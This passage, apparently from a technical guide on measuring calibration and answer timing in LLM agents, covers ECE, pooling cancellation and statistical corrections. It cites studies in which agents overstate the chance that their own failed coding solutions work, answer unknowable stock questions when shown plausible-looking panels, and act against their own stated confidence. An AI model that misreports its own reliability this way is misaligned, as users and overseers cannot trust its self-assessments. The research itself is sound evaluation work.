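All 200 answers fall into the same confidence bin, where underconfidence in history offsets overconfidence in chemistry, so the pooled ECE is zero. Splitting it into overconfidence and underconfidence doesn't help, because both parts are also zero. A chemist who relies on the agent's 70% confidence will still get wrong answers half the time.

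Pooling several versions of one model can also hide calibration error. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of two versions that always report 60% confidence but are 50% and 70% accurate. The pooled ECE is 0, although each version has an ECE of 0.1. The paper therefore calculates ECE for each version and averages the results.

If the pooled data and every group use the same bins, the pooled ECE is at most the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs. The difference between the two is the error that cancelled out in pooling, which in the example is the full 0.20.

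### How a small group is outweighed in CE

The CE of a whole test set is exactly the average of its groups' CEs, weighted by the number of traces. Suppose an agent has a CE of 0.05 on the 90% of questions that are simple lookups, and 0.80 on the 10% that require comparing several documents. Its total is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.125$$

The agent makes the wrong decision at four out of five turns on the harder questions, but its overall CE makes the timing problem look minor. The overall CE also depends on the mix of questions, and is 0.425 for a user whose questions are half lookups and half comparisons.

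A published total CE limits how high any group's CE can be. No group can have a negative CE, so a group that makes up a share *g* of the traces has a CE of at most CE/*g*. With a total of 0.125, a quarter of the questions could have a CE of up to 0.50, and a tenth could have a CE of 1, the worst possible value.

Shao and colleagues report one CE for each agent across all seven question sets. If the sets were equally large, ASearcher's CE of 0.302 would be compatible with any value from 0 to 1 on a single set, and with any value up to about 0.53 on the four multi-step sets combined. Separate values for single-step and multi-step questions would be especially useful because SeekBench's printed grading prompt can cause evidence to be labeled good too early on multi-step questions. If CE were much higher on those questions, an evaluator should check the labels before attributing the difference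 to the agent.

### Cancellation between subjects

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) demonstrated cancellation on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model LLaMA-65B had a lower ECE on all the subjects pooled together than on most of them individually. In one mix of five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, but every subject's own ECE was higher, and virology's was about 0.07, or 250% higher.

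Small samples explain some of this. If a model states 70% confidence on ten questions and has a 70% chance of answering each correctly, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will still average about 0.11 by luck. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 0.01. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their curves jagged, but they found the same pattern on XNLI, a larger set of questions about pairs of sentences.

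They also show that a threshold chosen from pooled data can miss its target on a new mixture of subjects. For the model PaLM 2-Large, they used data from all subjects to pick one confidence threshold above which 90% of answers should be right. When they tested it on 2,000 new mixtures of subjects, it reached 90% in only 64% of them. Their alternative uses a second model to predict, from 20 unlabelled questions, how reliable each confidence level is in a given mixture. Thresholds chosen this way reached the target in 85% of the mixtures, though recall, the share of right answers that clear the threshold, fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

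A correction fitted to pooled data can worsen calibration on some subjects. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) trained small models that choose between given options and assign a probability to each. To correct overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. The table shows the ECE of their smallest model before and after scaling.

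| Domain | Share of decisions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.8% | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 65.6% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 1.4% | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All together | 100% | 1.07% | 0.28% |

The model was overconfident on general questions and almost perfectly calibrated on medical ones. Lowering its confidence everywhere helped with the general questions but left it underconfident on the medical ones. The two errors then cancelled in the pooled data, so the pooled ECE fell by almost three quarters. But the average of the four domains' ECEs, weighted by their share of decisions, rose from 1.17% to 1.37%.

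The correction slightly improved the model's overall log loss, from 0.4323 to 0.4312. Log loss scores each probability separately, so errors can't cancel out. But the pooled ECE greatly overstates the benefit. Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each domain, and fitting a separate temperature for each one when the domain is known at the time of use.

### One agent behind most of a pooled gap

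An average over several agents can hide a problem with one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) audits a predictor that reads a coding agent's trace as it grows and stops the run once the predicted probability of success or of failure reaches 95%. Stopping early saves money, but it's only safe if these predictions are right about 95% of the time.

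Cao used 4,989 traces from ten agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. For each agent, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine. The gap is the predictor's average confidence when it stops a run, minus the share of those forecasts that came true. It measures the confidence of an outside predictor, not the agent's own.

For forecasts of success, the pooled gap was only 0.019. For gpt-5-mini it was 0.186, because the predictor was about 97% confident on average but only 78% of the runs succeeded. This agent accounted for less than a tenth of the success forecasts (235 of 2,465) but, going by the published counts, about nine tenths of the pooled gap. For the other nine agents together, the gap was below 0.002, partly because the predictor's underconfidence about some agents offset its overconfidence about others.

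Some of the error arises because agents succeed at different rates, so Cao adjusted the forecasts for each new agent's true success rate. Nobody knows that rate before the runs finish, so the adjustment can help diagnose the error but can't correct forecasts in practice.

| Forecast | Pooled gap before | Pooled gap after | Largest gaps for single agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.142 (gpt-5-mini) |
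| Failure | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.111 (Claude 4.5 Opus), 0.105 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The adjustment removed more than half of the pooled gap for failure forecasts, but the worst individual gaps remained.

Cao also left out each of the 45 possible pairs of agents in turn, so that one predictor judged both agents in a pair. The median difference between the two agents' gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. Both are below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem, so the results don't show that such forecasts transfer badly to new agents in general. Two of the three large gaps persisted across these runs, gpt-5-mini's for success and Claude Opus 4.6's for failure. The third, Claude 4.5 Opus's, did not meet the rule for persistence.

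The two persistent gaps did not clearly reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor made no success forecasts for gpt-5-mini there, so that gap could not be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 45 failure forecasts with a gap of 0.062, but the 95% interval ran from −0.109 to 0.256, which includes zero. Anyone using such a predictor on a new agent should measure the gap for that agent and kind of task.

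### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues looked for errors that depend on the stage of a run. At every step, they asked agents how likely the final answer was to be correct, then compared each reply with the outcome. Their trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) applies the ECE formula to the replies from all steps, so a five-step run contributes five confidence values.

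Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and its TC-ECE was 0.125. The table splits this result by step, with negative gaps indicating underconfidence and positive gaps overconfidence.

| Step | Average stated confidence | Share that succeeded | Runs that reached it | Gap | Gap after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.657 | 300 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
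| 2 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 299 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.680 | 256 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.345 | 55 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.276 | 29 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 0.453 | 0.133 | 15 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was not confident enough at the start and far too confident in long runs. Steps 4 to 6 make up only a tenth of the checkpoints, so they barely affect the pooled figure. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all the checkpoints (last column), TC-ECE fell to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew.

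They then tested longer runs on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. They also repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

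On ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" means the last ten. All four cases showed overconfidence late in the run, but early on some showed overconfidence and others underconfidence. The late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on only 13 checkpoints, and only the two small open models had runs of up to 50 steps.

Late checkpoints come only from runs that are still going, and most of those fail, because successful runs tend to end early. The agents could have accounted for this in their stated confidence by counting their own steps. On ALFWorld, a forecast based only on the step number had a TC-ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.209 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence.

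An evaluator can also break CE down by stage by calculating the share of wrong decisions at each turn. In the four traces worked by hand earlier, the agent decided wrongly in 1 of 4 traces at turn 1, 1 of 3 at turn 2, 2 of 2 at turn 3 and 1 of 2 at turn 4. The mistake at turn 1 was a premature answer, and the later ones were all failures to answer.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated whole

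Even when an agent's confidence is calibrated at every step, multiplying the steps' confidences can give the wrong chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with the example of a coin.

Multiplying calibrated confidences for each step of a task can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step's confidence is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

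The product ignores whether the steps tend to succeed together. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the steps' chances of success and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For the coin, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. It equals 0.5 when the outcomes always match (ρ = 1) and 0 when they are always opposite (ρ = −1).

The example depends on judging each step by its own local goal. We could instead count a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. In the second version of the coin, the first step would then always count as a failure, and its confidence of 0.5 would no longer be calibrated. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, so this definition relies on already knowing what the confidence is meant to estimate.

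In real runs, correct steps tended to occur together. On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues counted a step by Qwen3.5-9B as correct if it didn't take the model further from the goal. When they multiplied the steps' success rates, they got a prediction that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without a mistake, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

Overconfidence at single steps can matter more than correlation between steps. When Qwen2.5-32B attempted four unrelated maths problems in one conversation, the product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, but it got all four right only 42% of the time. Multiplying its true success rates gives 0.37, which is much closer to 42%. Because the problems were unrelated, there was little room for correlation, which could matter more in ordinary agent runs. An evaluator who cares about whole tasks should compare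 the agent's confidence in the whole task with whether the task succeeded.

### Choosing groups and testing them

Anyone who slices the data finely enough will find a group that looks badly calibrated, even if none is. If an evaluator tests 20 well-calibrated groups separately at the 95% confidence level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With MMLU's 57 subjects, it is 95%.

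Picking the worst group also exaggerates miscalibration. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same checkpoints as the HotpotQA runs. Its ECE at the worst step was typically 2.2 times the pooled value, and sometimes five times. The real agent's ratio was 2.3, so that ratio was not evidence of a problem at any particular step. The late overconfidence was visible only in the signed gaps, which rose steadily from step to step.

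The best protection is to choose the groups before seeing any results. For a search agent, sensible choices include the subject, the number of steps a question requires, whether the question has an answer, and the search tool. The groups shouldn't depend on what the agent did. Grouping by trace length, for instance, would always make the shortest traces look badly calibrated, since a one-turn trace that ends in an answer has a CE of 1.

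An evaluator may not know in advance where an agent is badly calibrated. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) contrasts methods that check a specified set of groups with methods that search the data for badly calibrated regions. A region found by searching is only a hypothesis until the miscalibration also appears on new questions. Cao's two persistent gaps have a similar weakness, since Cao selected them from 20 combinations of agent and forecast and then retested them mostly on the same traces. Both intervals would still exclude zero after a correction for 20 comparisons, but the only new tasks came from TerminalBench, and the results there didn't confirm either gap.

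The simplest such correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each 95% interval becomes a 99.75% interval, which is about 1.5 times as wide. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It applies the full correction to the strongest result, then relaxes it step by step for weaker results, stopping at the first one that fails. When Lin and colleagues compared confidence estimates on HotpotQA, five of twelve differences passed the ordinary 95% test, but only two passed under Holm's method.

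Some drops in accuracy are large enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Yan and Guo compared their middle-sized and largest models on 55 data sources without this correction, and warned that about three results would look significant by chance. The larger model was significantly worse on only one source, a product catalogue, where accuracy fell by 6.4 points (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6). That drop is about ten times its standard error, so it would survive any reasonable correction. From the smallest model to the middle one, accuracy fell significantly on six sources, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. The weakest of those results are better treated as leads to follow up.

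The intervals are too narrow if the evaluator treats related results as independent. Turns from one trace share a question and an outcome, which is another reason to resample whole questions, including any repeated runs. In Yan and Guo's general domain, many decisions came from the same source record. Resampling whole records gave a standard error of accuracy 4.2 to 4.6 times as large as treating all 96,922 decisions as independent did. The accuracy estimate was therefore only about as precise as one from 5,000 independent decisions. The effect was smaller on the short HotpotQA runs, where resampling whole runs instead of checkpoints widened Lin and colleagues' margin from ±0.027 to ±0.032.

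Each group also needs enough traces to show the difference that matters. If the errors of individual traces have a standard deviation of 0.3, as assumed earlier, a group of 100 traces has a margin of about ±0.06, or ±0.09 after a correction for 20 groups. A group with a CE of 0.80 would stand out from others at 0.05 even with 25 traces, but reliably detecting a group at 0.15 would take well over 100.

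Leaving out small groups can hide the miscalibration that a breakdown is meant to reveal. Lin and colleagues calculated ECE only for steps with at least 30 checkpoints, which excluded steps 5 and 6, where the agent was most overconfident. They recommend reporting the sample size and signed gap for such groups, because the signed gap, the difference between confidence and success, needs far less data than a binned ECE.

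## Comparing what agents say about their confidence with what they do

ECE is easier to measure than CE because it needs no evidence labels, but an agent with well-calibrated confidence may not answer at the right time. The ECE formula covers only the answers an agent gave, so an agent that starts answering eight times as many questions can keep the same ECE, even if it should have declined all of them.

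### Questions whose answers nobody could know

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) reports a jump of that size in 12 frontier models. The experiment used 40 cases, each pairing a share with a date. The models played an analyst's assistant, and a client asked them whether the share's price would be higher ten trading days later. They could give a probability, search the web for information up to that date, or decline because nobody could know. Declining was correct, since short-term price moves are close to a coin toss. All the dates fell after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of the cases.

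| What the model saw | Share of decisions in which it answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Each decision amounts to a trace with one turn and no good evidence, so an answer has an error of 1 and anything else has an error of 0. CE therefore equals the share of decisions in which the models answered, and the full panel raised it from 0.065 to 0.540. Over the same range, the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50 rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points, so someone who read only the probabilities would have concluded that the panel made little difference.

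Two details weaken this contrast. First, the prompt asked for a probability only when the model chose to answer. If the models followed that instruction, the 4.7 comes from about 31 answers and the 7.7 from about 260, so the two figures describe different sets of decisions. Second, most of the answers were hedged, and a client might well take "52%" to mean "I don't know". If we count only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Still, the hedged forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a constant 50%.

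### Invented panels

Aggarwal then tested whether the information in the panel mattered, using 24 combinations of asset and date. The models answered in 24.5% of decisions with a short display and 37.6% with a full panel. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every number came from another date. The models could not detect the swap because Aggarwal kept the invented panels consistent. The result shows that they responded to the presence of a professional-looking panel, regardless of its numbers.

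The 90% interval for the difference between wholly invented and real panels runs from −4.5 to +2.7 percentage points. Aggarwal counts a difference within 5 points as equivalence, but chose that margin after seeing the first estimate. The paper sometimes describes the short display as no panel, although it contained a price, a recent change and two indicators. In a separate test, seven models never answered when they saw no indicators, and answered in 5.4% of decisions with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

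### Why the number of bins matters

For the answers given with the full panel, ECE was 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15. An evaluator with a pass mark of 0.10 would have passed these models with five bins and failed them with ten. Two groups of answers suggest why:

| Stated probability of a rise | Answers | Share of cases in which the price rose |
|---|---|---|
| 35–45% | 96 | 66.7% |
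| 55–65% | 85 | 35.3% |

Using ten bins puts a boundary at 50%, which keeps the two groups apart. With five, one bin covers 40% to 60% and can mix many of their answers together. Suppose the groups' average stated confidence were 40% and 60%. Measured separately, the groups have gaps of 0.27 and 0.25. In a single bin, the average stated confidence would be 49% and the price would have risen in 52% of cases. The gap would be only 0.03 because the opposite errors cancel, as they did for history and chemistry in the earlier example.

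A bin with few answers can show a large gap by chance, so more bins are not always better. An evaluator should fix the number of bins in advance and also report the result for a few other numbers. Aggarwal also fitted a rising curve to the outcomes, which requires no bins, and found that the probabilities barely separated rises from falls.

The problem didn't show in the overall average either. The models' mean forecast was 49.1%, and the price rose in 50.6% of cases, so the forecasts looked unbiased. But their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen rise received a higher probability than a randomly chosen fall, was 0.346. Guessing would give 0.5, so the models ranked outcomes worse than chance. This doesn't show that betting against them would make money. They agreed with one another on 90% of cases and tended to follow recent price trends, so if the market reversed in the weeks tested,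 they would all have been wrong together.

Scoring the forecasts differently avoids the cancellation. A 40% chance of a rise is a 60% chance that the price won't rise, so an evaluator can treat both groups in the table as predictions of direction made with about 60% confidence. Only about a third of those predictions were right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.26 with either five bins or ten. ECE can show that these forecasts were bad, but not that the models should have declined to answer. A model that answered every question with "50%" would have an ECE close to zero and a CE of 1.

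### Answerable questions and Youden's J

A model that declines every unknowable question may have good judgment, or it may decline everything. To tell the difference, Aggarwal built three more sets of questions, about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, and added control questions that could be answered from the panels. One asked whether a momentum indicator printed on the panel was above 42.6. The 12 models declined none of the 864 control questions and answered 99.9% of them correctly, so they could read the panels.

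Youden's J combines the two kinds of question by subtracting one decline rate from the other:

$$J = P(\text{decline} \mid \text{unknowable}) - P(\text{decline} \mid \text{answerable})$$

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that always declines has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never declines has 0 − 0 = 0. Both of these baselines stay at 0 for any mix of questions, whereas the CE of never answering depends on how often good evidence turns up. No model declined an answerable question, so each model's J equals its value in the "declined" column below, which covers unknowable questions with the fullest panel in the three new sets.

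| Model | Answered | Searched | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered these questions, so its CE on them would be 0, but its J is only 0.667 because it searched a third of the time. J is the fairer score here because the questions are about the future, so searching can't find the answers. On ordinary questions, where a search may find the answer, J would penalize sensible searching.

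A model could also get a high J in this test without any judgment, because every unknowable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did. Declining every question with that word would give a J of 1. The weather questions have another problem, because their panels included a rain forecast, which has some skill even ten days ahead, so a model that repeated the forecast may have been right to answer. Weather had the highest answer rate of the three sets, 55.7%, against 36.8% for sport and 34.7% for cryptocurrency.

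### Which models answered, and the effect of asking first

In the test with invented panels, only the three Claude models responded strongly to the display. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short display, 62.5% with the real panel and 70.8% with invented indicators. Four models never answered, though one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered nearly every time, and the other two models responded weakly.

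Models moved between these groups when the questions changed. With the real panel, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% of the time in this test but 86.1% in the three new sets, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 45.8% to 0%. To know how a model behaves, a developer therefore has to test it on the questions it will face.

On the original 40 cases, Aggarwal removed most of the panel's effect by telling the models to classify whether the question could be known before they decided what to do. The answer rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, without measurably worsening performance on answerable questions. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent only lowered it to 47.6%. Under the classification instruction, models with the full panel classified the question as unknowable 90% of the time, and then answered in only 0.9% of those cases.

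Aggarwal concludes that the models could make the judgment but did not use it. The instruction may also have hinted at the right response, since in pilot runs an explicit "unknowable" option alone suppressed the effect. The large drop fits both explanations. Aggarwal worked alone, took one response per model and case, and had only 40 and 24 events in the two main tests, so other groups should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

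Asking agents for a number that fits the decision can also help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the request. When uncertainty about the request was high, the software asked the user for clarification. On household tasks, half of which lacked details, the score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence number.

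### Does better calibration come with better decisions?

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models' actions matched their confidence. They recorded each model's confidence in its answers to trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they offered the model a reliable search tool and told it to search only if unsure. A consistent model would search more often on questions where its confidence was low. Two other experiments tested whether models bet in line with their forecasts and whether they stood by confident answers when a user disputed them.

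Across the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Seven models are too few to rule out a link, but these results give no reason to use ECE as a substitute for measuring decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models the same questions with different stated penalties for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. Models kept answering almost everything, even when abstaining was clearly better. Wang and colleagues also checked how often each decision agreed with Chow's rule, applied to the model's own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and at penalties of 10 or more, the model with the best ECE agreed least often:

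| Model | ECE | Decisions that agreed with its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 0.474 (lowest of ten) | 11.9% (lowest) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.726 | 61.9% (highest) |

Even when a model's actions match its stated confidence, that confidence may be inaccurate. A model that always says "99%" and always answers is perfectly consistent at a penalty of 10, however often it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues had software apply Chow's rule to the stated confidences, all ten models lost fewer points. But all ten still scored below the zero they would have earned by always abstaining, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the stated confidences were useful.

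In other experiments, models' actions matched their stated confidence more closely. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. Better-calibrated estimates should lead to better decisions in that setting.

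In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it answered multiple-choice questions. Strengthening the pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and weakening it made the model abstain more.

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for their confidence in an answer and later let them either show that answer to a user or withdraw it. For four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence stated in verbal categories predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. ECE compares stated confidence only with correctness, so it doesn't measure how well that confidence predicts the model's decisions.

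These positive results come from single decisions made without a search tool that could change the evidence. They support asking models about their confidence, but they don't show that a model with a low ECE on a question set will also have a low ECE as an agent that searches for several turns.

### Agents' predictions of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software tasks. A fresh agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

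| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |

The reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of working. An operator who accepted every solution rated 70% or higher would have accepted most of the failures.

Lowering all the predictions improves ECE but may not help the operator. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was only 0.58, and rescaling can't improve it because the order of the predictions stays the same. The correction probably moved most predictions close to the true success rate of 35%, which would make them about as unhelpful as the constant 0.65 in the opening example.

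Claude Opus 4.5's predictions during its runs showed a similar pattern. From a quarter of the way through to halfway, ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19, but AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Predictions dropped for successful and failed runs alike, which brought the average closer to the true success rate. With 100 tasks, the change in AUROC could be chance, but the better ECE didn't come with a better ability to spot failures.

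### Search tools and code tools

An ECE measured without tools may also not apply to the same model with tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools described in the prompt, and after reinforcement learning to use them. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so changes in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison.

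| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues say this is because search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while code returns a definite result or an error. However, they used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, and trained the two agents differently, so the tool may not be the only cause. The study also covers only one small model. Even after training with code, that model was 87–89% confident in its wrong answers on two maths sets.

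### Judging a source useless and searching it again

Aggarwal's models answered when they should have declined. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their October 2026 study of unreliable search tools, where agents recognized that a source was useless but kept searching it. The researchers asked the agent to judge each result in one word, "useful" or "useless", in a copy of the conversation. The original conversation didn't include this exchange, so the question couldn't influence the agent's next action.

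When the source failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also recognized at least 77% of the relevant passages, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on only one of 292. For the three smallest models, answering at that point would have succeeded 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for continuing.

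Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching don't fully explain this. By its own estimates, Llama-3.1-8B should have answered immediately at 595 points in its runs, but it did so at only 32. Agents shown a running count of their useless results didn't use it to decide when to stop, either. Zhang and colleagues created most of the useless results by swapping in passages from unrelated questions, which are easy to recognize. When the passages were on the right topic, the agents' judgments were less accurate, but the agents still answered at most 23% of questions after five useless results.

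Neither ECE nor CE detects this fault, because ECE doesn't measure how the agent judged its search results, and CE counts every search without good evidence as correct.

### Well-timed answers without sound judgment

A good CE doesn't prove good judgment either, because it measures when an agent answered but not why. A model that always answers has a perfect CE of 0 on the control questions alone, where answering was right. Only the unknowable questions can show that it answers regardless, and GPT-5.4 answered every one of those in Aggarwal's three new sets.

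An agent can also get a low CE on a longer trace by habit rather than judgment. Suppose it always answers at turn 2, whatever its first search returned. If one search is enough for every test question, its states are 0 and 2 and its CE is 0. Its CE would be 0.5 if the questions needed two searches.

To test whether an agent bases its decision to answer on evidence, an evaluator can compare traces at the same turn. If the agent answers at turn 3 equally often with and without good evidence, it is probably deciding by the number of turns or a deadline. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for useless results. They took the answer rate after an unbroken run of useless results and subtracted the rate at the same step after a history that included a useful one. The difference should be positive if an agent stops because useless results have piled up. It was between −0.11 and −0.02 for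 the four open models on their own, and between 0.33 and 0.37 when software forced an answer after five useless results.

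## Adding other scores and writing the report

CE doesn't depend on whether an answer was right or on the agent's stated confidence, so an evaluator who cares about either has to report another score as well. The usual ones require a stated confidence and a judgment of correctness for every question, including those the agent would otherwise have left unanswered.

### Risk-coverage curves

Suppose an operator releases only the answers whose stated confidence reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that get a released answer, and selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

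In the opening example, releasing only the 12 answers at a confidence of 0.90 gives 60% coverage and 25% risk. Releasing the eight at 0.30 as well gives 100% coverage and 35% risk.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes a trade-off in which rejecting more examples lowers both risk and coverage. But risk falls only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An agent that always states a confidence of 0.65 has only one point on its curve, at full coverage.

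The curve depends only on how the agent's confidence ranks its answers. If the agent had stated 0.90 and 0.30 as 0.52 and 0.51, its curve would be the same, even though nobody could read the new numbers as chances of being right.

Evaluators often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers released by the number of all questions instead of by all answers released. The table shows how much one wrong answer adds to each area when an agent ranks 20 answers by confidence.

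| Rank of the wrong answer | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| 10th | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 20th (least confident) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

An error in first place counts 72 times as much as one in last place under AURC, but 20 times as much under AUGRC. In one of Traub and colleagues' tests, on a set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its answers better, yet had the worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, caused this. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six data sets.

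An agent that decides when to abstain produces a single point on a plot of risk against coverage, rather than a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such a model with a confidence threshold at the same coverage. If the model answers 40% of questions, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 40% of answers pass, then compares the risk of the two methods.

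Some models don't vary their stated confidence enough for these scores to be useful. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions, 292 of its 296 valid replies were "100".

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, April 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages an agent's points over all possible penalties for a wrong answer. The score depends on the size of the agent's confidence values as well as their ranking.

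For a user with threshold *t*, the points are those that Kalai and colleagues proposed: 1 for a right answer, −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The evaluator assumes that the user accepts the answer whenever the stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. Above *s* the user rejects it and the points are 0, so only thresholds from 0 to *s* contribute to the average. For a right answer this gives

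$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s$$

For a wrong answer, −*t*/(1 − *t*) is the same as 1 − 1/(1 − *t*), so

$$\int_0^s \left(1-\frac{1}{1-t}\right)dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

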